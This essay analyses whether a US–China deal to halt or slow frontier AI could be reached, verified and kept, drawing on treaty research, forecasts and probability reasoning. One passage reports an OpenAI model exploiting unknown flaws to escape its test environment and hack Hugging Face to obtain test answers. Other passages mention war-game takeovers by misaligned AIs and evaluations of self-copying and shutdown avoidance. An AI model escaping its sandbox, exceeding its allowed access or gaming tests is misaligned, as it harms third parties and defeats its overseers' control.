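The risk might fall because officials get used to the arrangement, or because better AI helps hold it together. The scenario in *Plan A by AI 2040* includes reliable lie detection for people as well as AIs. But there are also reasons to expect the risk to rise. Forethought worries that presidents will change and public support may wane, while the deal depends on both governments staying convinced of the danger. A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and Xi would be in his mid-eighties by its tenth year.

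These odds are a bigger problem for a halt that needs thirty years than for a plan that achieves most of its aims in ten. The Plan A author who gave the five-year estimate adds that if a deal collapsed after three years, a slowdown would already have produced useful safety research by better AIs, whereas a halt would mainly have gained time. He guesses that a halt would also be more likely to collapse, though he isn't confident. Supporters of a halt reply that "train nothing more capable" is a simple rule with a natural stopping point, and that an agreement that keeps raising its limit gives its members something new to argue about each year. No past treaty has tested either claim.

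*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a slowdown that starts too early, or that governments run badly, could use up the political will for a better one later. Its author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

### Whether treaties do what they are for

A treaty can last for decades without achieving anything. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, PNAS, 2022) is the broadest attempt to find out how often this happens. It identified 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties and statistically combined the results of the 82 that met a higher standard of quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not.

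Of the treaty design features studied, only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. The treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing what governments regarded as normal behaviour than through slow legal processes.

This finding favours proposals with built-in penalties, such as MIRI's draft and Plan A. It also gives some support to the idea that members should keep benefiting from a deal, since they do under trade agreements, although trade differs from AI in many other ways.

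Researchers can't assign treaties to countries at random, so the review's results may partly reflect differences between countries that sign and countries that don't, which statistical adjustment can't remove. The success of an arms treaty is also hard to measure, because it may consist of preventing a build-up that would otherwise have happened. Most importantly, an average over many kinds of treaty is a poor guide to an agreement between two nuclear powers that can each retaliate if the other cheats. Governments can't enforce a human rights treaty this way, because they can't punish a neighbour's abuses by committing their own. Although the review is a good reason to distrust an AI agreement that relies on good intentions, it is a weak reason to expect a well-enforced one to fail.

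### Deciding in advance how it ends

Governments may hesitate to sign a halt if they can't see how it would end. Finke compared eight agreements, including START I, the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none defines the conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and should lapse. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. START I and the ABM Treaty let a party withdraw if it judged that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

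Finke considers several ways to decide when to relax a cap on AI training. A fixed date is easy to check and has plenty of precedent, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the final years preparing to race again. Progress in safety research and in society's defences would track the danger much better, but experts don't agree on how to measure that progress. If the cap were relaxed after a period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep it could cause an accident.

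He therefore recommends doing it in two stages, as governments did for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to little more than research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. An AI agreement would instead set the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later. It would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

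Members could also withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. Finke bases that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If the notice period were longer, an outside country that had just obtained enough chips to match the members might build a data centre and catch up while they were still bound by the agreement. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, he would drop the withdrawal clause.

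This design's weak point is that the deal ends after five years unless members act together to continue it, so a government that wanted to resume racing would only have to refuse. If the cap instead stayed until everyone agreed to lift it, a government that wanted to keep its rivals down could block its removal. Finke's version is probably easier to get governments to sign than that alternative, but also harder to sustain.

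His use of the Washington Naval Treaty also deserves caution. He cites its relative success as a reason to do without a withdrawal clause, but the treaty, which capped the major navies' battleships from 1922, let members end it with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and a new naval race followed.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also quotes the plan's argument that the best versions of a halt would stop development for several years while the world planned how to resume. Dave Friedman rejects the plan's grand bargain, but he agrees that a deal shouldn't depend on lasting for ever. He wants withdrawal periods, outsiders to settle disputes, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader.

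### How far evidence can move these beliefs

The two views of political change imply different responses to a shock. If politics can move suddenly, we should expect a serious AI accident to lead within months to limits that nobody would have proposed the week before. If interests dominate, we should expect leaders to express concern, blame each other and return to their old positions. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that Washington's response to Anthropic's Mythos model would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. That supports the view that domestic politics can change suddenly, but, like the pandemic, it is little evidence about agreements between rivals.

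Such tests would be fairer if both sides agreed on triggers, as Vitalik Buterin suggests. His tentative examples include a super-pandemic, unemployment above 25% and an incident involving autonomous killer drones. If too few of them happened within a set time, the worriers would soften their position. The article supports the idea but casts doubt on whether anyone would honour the bargain, because developers have rushed past supposed red lines before. Even so, individuals can write down their own triggers now, making it harder to reinterpret every event in their favour later.

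Beliefs about how long agreements last will change more slowly. Suppose an optimist thinks a deal has a 3% chance of failing each year and a pessimist thinks 10%. The optimist would give the deal an 86% chance of lasting five years, and the pessimist would give it 59%. If it did last, that would favour the optimist's view by a factor of only about 1.5. An observer who had thought the two views equally likely would then give the optimist's view a 59% chance of being right.

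Some events would be more informative than the passing of time. Suppose an American president who had campaigned against the deal took office and kept it anyway. If the optimist had given that an 80% chance and the pessimist 30%, the same evenly divided observer would become 73% confident that the optimist was right. But the first chance to see this would come years after the signing, so it can't help anyone decide whether to sign.

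## Which disagreements evidence could settle

Engineers could find out within a few years how well inspectors can detect forbidden training, but nobody can learn how long an AI deal would last until one is signed. The table sorts all seven cruxes by how far evidence could narrow each disagreement.

| Question | Evidence that would count | When it could arrive | How much is left to priors |
|---|---|---|---|
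| Could inspectors catch a cheat? | Trials in which engineers hide training and inspectors look for it | One to two years after governments pay for them | Little for declared sites, more for hidden ones |
| How fast does know-how spread? | Efficiency experiments on larger models; the lag between leaders and followers | Within a year, except for how followers would do after a stop | Some |
| How soon will superintelligence come? | The speed-up of AI research, and whether it compounds | Every few months, but perhaps conclusive only on arrival | Some, and more on what it could do |
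| Could governments enforce a stop? | New laws, court rulings, estimates of smuggling | One to three years | Some |
| Does restraint serve each state? | Accidents; progress or failure in alignment research | Irregularly | About half |
| Do both governments want a deal? | Concessions that cost them something | At any time, or never | Most |
| Would a deal come in time and last? | Reactions to crises; survival under new leaders | Mostly after signing | Most |

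### Why the cruxes fall where they do

The disagreement over verification is the easiest to test, because engineers can build the equipment and then try to beat it. Friedman points out that Plan A's own assessment lists core tasks in physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Kokotajlo replies in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a deal could begin without new equipment. The two governments could send people to every data centre to check by touch that the chips are cold and switched off. The chips would earn nothing while they were off, so on this view better equipment would mainly make checking cheaper. But no trial can show that a country has no secret site, because a search may also find nothing when a site is well hidden.

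How fast AI capabilities spread is also mostly an empirical question. Researchers can repeat the efficiency experiments on larger models and keep measuring how far followers lag behind the leaders. It is harder to determine how much compute a secret project would need, because nobody can measure the minimum needed for superintelligence without coming close to building it. A sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, says that the plan's case on covert projects depends heavily on guesses about this amount, which it calls plausible but uncertain.

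New evidence about timelines appears constantly, but forecasts have not stabilized. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his median date was 2027 when his team began writing AI 2027 and 2028 when it published the scenario. His median moved to 2030 in late 2025 and was back to about 2028 by August 2026. Forecasts will become firmer as the event approaches, when governments have the least time to use them.

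It is even harder to settle what a superintelligence could do. Ramez Naam, who doubts that AI can improve itself explosively, says he would need to see a "believable model" of how better software alone could produce runaway improvement. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that good models exist and that Naam rejects them as unbelievable. It adds that Plan A's scenario doesn't rely on software alone. People with different priors will disagree about whether a given model is believable, which makes Naam's condition hard to use as a test.

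Evidence could settle only part of the disagreement about enforcement. Judges may rule on how far export law reaches, Congress may pass a law or fail to, and analysts will update their smuggling estimates. All of this is evidence about US enforcement, but almost none of it shows whether the Chinese Communist Party would let outsiders inspect its armed forces.

Evidence could settle only part of the disagreement about restraint. Accidents and research results can change a government's estimate of the danger, but they can't determine how much it should care about being ahead of its rival. People also disagree about which side has to prove its case. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok opposes big sacrifices without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions at hand". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asks how governments should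 respond if the chance of human extinction were "only" 10%. Two people could agree on the 10% and still disagree about whether it justifies a halt.

Both sides agree that the political will for a halt does not yet exist, and MIRI's own draft says so. They disagree about what leaders would want after events that have not happened. Intelligence reports can't settle this, because the leaders themselves don't know. Evidence can still matter indirectly. Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side, and that they won't want a deal while they hold both beliefs. An accident could change the first belief, and a widening American lead could change the second. Friedman doubts that a change of belief would produce a deal, and only a deal that followed such a change could prove him wrong.

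Estimates of durability depend on priors for the same reason, though parts of the question are testable. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives roughly a 70% chance that reliable lie detection will arrive in time to help, and engineers will find out whether it works. War games provide weaker evidence. In about ten of the AI Futures Project's games, the players began with an informal US–China agreement to do something like Plan A, and these games went much better on average than the rest. But in one of them, the governments limited compute without making research public, and learned little about alignment. A new American administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this has happened about twice.

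### How the beliefs combine

A lasting stop requires leaders to want a deal, negotiators to find terms, engineers to have the checks ready, and the deal to hold. The chance of all four is a product:

P(stop) = P(leaders want it) × P(terms, if they want it) × P(checks ready, if there are terms) × P(it holds, if all that happens)

The table gives invented odds that an optimist and a pessimist might assign to each step. Because these odds multiply, the table shows each step's share of the gap on a logarithmic scale, where two steps count equally if the optimist's and pessimist's odds differ by the same ratio.

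| Step | Optimist | Pessimist | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders want a deal | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 45% |
| They find terms | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 22% |
| Checks are ready | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% |
| The deal holds | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 | 18% |
| All four | 20% | 0.9% | 22 | 100% |

The two political steps at the top account for about two-thirds of the gap. If flawless inspection trials persuaded the pessimist to adopt the optimist's 0.8 for the checks, her answer would rise from 0.9% to 1.4%. If she instead adopted the optimist's figure for what leaders want, it would rise to 3.6%. With these numbers, the question that engineers can test most easily has the least effect on the answer. For someone whose pessimism came mainly from fear of secret data centres, the checks would account for more of the gap, and the trials would be much more informative.

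### Why the product is often too low

The steps are not independent. If a frightening accident makes leaders want a deal, it will probably also make them more generous over terms, readier to pay for inspections and slower to walk away. Suppose there is a 30% chance of such a scare. With a scare, each of the four steps has an 80% chance, and without one, 20%. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 38% chance, and multiplying 38% by itself four times gives 2%. The true chance is six times as high:

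0.3 × 0.8⁴ + 0.7 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 12%

The formula is sound if the probability of each step after the first is conditional on the earlier ones. In this example, if leaders want a deal, a scare has probably happened, so the chance of finding terms is 58%. People seldom make that adjustment fully. Some steps can also make later ones less likely, since leaders in a panic might sign before the checks are ready, or blame each other for the accident.

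Splitting a forecast into many steps lowers the estimate further. Friedman's objection to Plan A names five things on which the governments could disagree, from who keeps the lead to who gets the gains. An optimist who sees a 60% chance that they find terms might, if asked about each item separately, put the chance of agreement on each at 80%. Multiplying those gives 33%, so his estimate has almost halved although he has learned nothing new. The five items are not independent, because negotiators trade one against another.

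Forecasters have had this argument before about AI itself. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* relies on such a chain. One reader objected that the framework leaves out events that could raise the overall probability, such as a conflict over Taiwan that speeds up AI development, and questioned whether the estimates were fully conditional. The respondent accepted that people could reasonably disagree with some of the forecasts and asked what odds the reader would put on the Taiwan effect.

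There are also several routes to a stop. Plan A lists five, and Kokotajlo mentions a sixth, in which the United States slows down alone and hopes that China follows. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought it more likely that Washington would take over the AI companies, and noted that the country once banned alcohol. If the main route has a 5% chance and three others have 3% each, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 13% if they were independent. But an American president who wants to race would block nearly all of them, so the chance is somewhere between 5% and 13%.

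Partial success also complicates the calculation, because a chain that ends in "yes" or "no" leaves out its benefits. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who worked on Plan A, thinks a partial or badly executed version of the plan would still do much of the good.

A chain can also have too few steps, which makes the answer too high. The same reader of the announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI with China at all. That connection is a separate step, but the four steps above include it in "leaders want a deal".

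When Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first read Plan A, he thought that too many unlikely things had to go right. He later decided that he had confused "unrealistic" with "a really hard problem". *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that any detailed scenario contains unlikely events, and that one without them would be even less likely. That is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it doesn't make this one more likely. The article also says that a plan should rely on as few lucky breaks as possible.

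### The odds people actually give

Published odds for Plan A seem to conflict. Friedman reports that its individual authors gave it 3–15%, while *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives 5–20%. The second range covers Plan A "or something like it", which is more likely than Plan A alone. Opinions had also changed. In the Lawfare interview, recorded on 3 August, the host read out revised estimates from Kokotajlo, who had raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30% to 20%.

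Kokotajlo changed his estimates after one of the most alarming AI accidents so far, in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, in search of the answers to its test. By Bayes' rule, he treated the news as evidence against Plan D, the race, by a factor of about 1.7, but as evidence for Plan A by a factor of only about 1.2. Plan A gained just three of the ten points that Plan D lost. Most of the rest presumably went to plans in which the United States slows down without a deal, confronts China or shuts AI down.

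These are the odds that governments adopt the plan, not that it lasts. If the authors' 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years also applies to the broader target, the chance of a deal still working well after a decade is roughly 3–10%. The midpoint between the invented optimist's and pessimist's estimates is about 4% on a logarithmic scale. This places the authors, whose plan for a slowdown is the best known, closer to the middle of the dispute than to its optimistic end.

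Scott Alexander gives talks with China a 15% chance of success, but he is estimating something different, because he assumes that Washington already wants a pause. His estimate covers both Beijing's willingness and the terms, and he sets a high standard for the result.

Forecasting markets and expert panels could make such estimates easier to compare, but only with narrow questions. A high price on "a US–China agreement on AI" would show little, because the dialogue that the two governments set up in September might already count as one. A better question would be whether, by the end of 2029, each country will have in force a numerical limit on training runs that the other's inspectors can check. Traders could also forecast the same outcome conditional on a serious AI accident, and the difference between the two prices would show how much they expect an accident to raise the chance of such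 limits.

### When careful people compared their cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tried to find out how much near-term evidence could reduce a deep disagreement about AI (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). For eight weeks in 2023, it brought together 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, in an adversarial collaboration, where opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

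The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the danger. For each question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then think it was that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers could then calculate how much the answer should narrow the gap on average.

By the end of the study, the median worried participant put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly AI would have severe effects on humanity,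 since the groups' forecasts of such effects were much closer over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

A later study by the institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), gives another reason not to expect views to converge quickly. It checked forecasts that superforecasters and experts had made in 2022. On average, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But the study found no clear link between people's short-term accuracy and how worried they were about the long term, so the results did not show whom to believe about the long-term danger.

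Both studies covered the danger of AI, not whether governments can stop the race. Evidence may settle more of the disagreement about stopping, because the relevant events are years away, not decades, and some of the cruxes concern machines that engineers can test. It may settle less, because the political steps depend on decisions that a few leaders have yet to make. As far as the published debate shows, nobody has run the same exercise with, say, Plan A's authors and Friedman on opposite sides, though it would cost little.

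### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Vitalik Buterin proposes that the two sides agree on a list of triggers. Neither would have to persuade the other, because each would expect events to prove it right. The side that turned out to be right would then have a stronger claim to get its way.

The list is useful only if the two sides give its events very different odds. Suppose worriers see a 70% chance of a listed event happening within two years, and sceptics see a 10% chance. An observer who starts out 50% confident in the worriers' view should move to 88% if the event happens in that time and to 25% if it doesn't.

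Buterin's own tentative examples are weaker than this. A super-pandemic could have a natural cause, and unemployment might pass 25% only after AI had taken over AI research. Measurements inside the companies would provide evidence sooner, for example if outside evaluators found twice in a row that AI had tripled the overall pace of progress. For a US–China deal, Beijing would also have to trust the evaluators.

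Developers have rushed past red lines before, so it remains doubtful whether anyone would honour such a bargain. But *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports comments from Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and opposes the plan. He observes that a lot of what the plan calls for is already happening, although people had said that the public would never wake up. Governments took those steps after the alarming events, however, without having promised anything beforehand.

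A trigger is harder to ignore if its consequence follows automatically. Under the Iran nuclear deal, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025 and the sanctions came back, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. Congress could write a similar rule for AI that would cap the compute companies use for research once evaluators reported an agreed speed-up. A later Congress could repeal the rule, but it would have to do so in a public vote, just after the event the rule's supporters had warned about.
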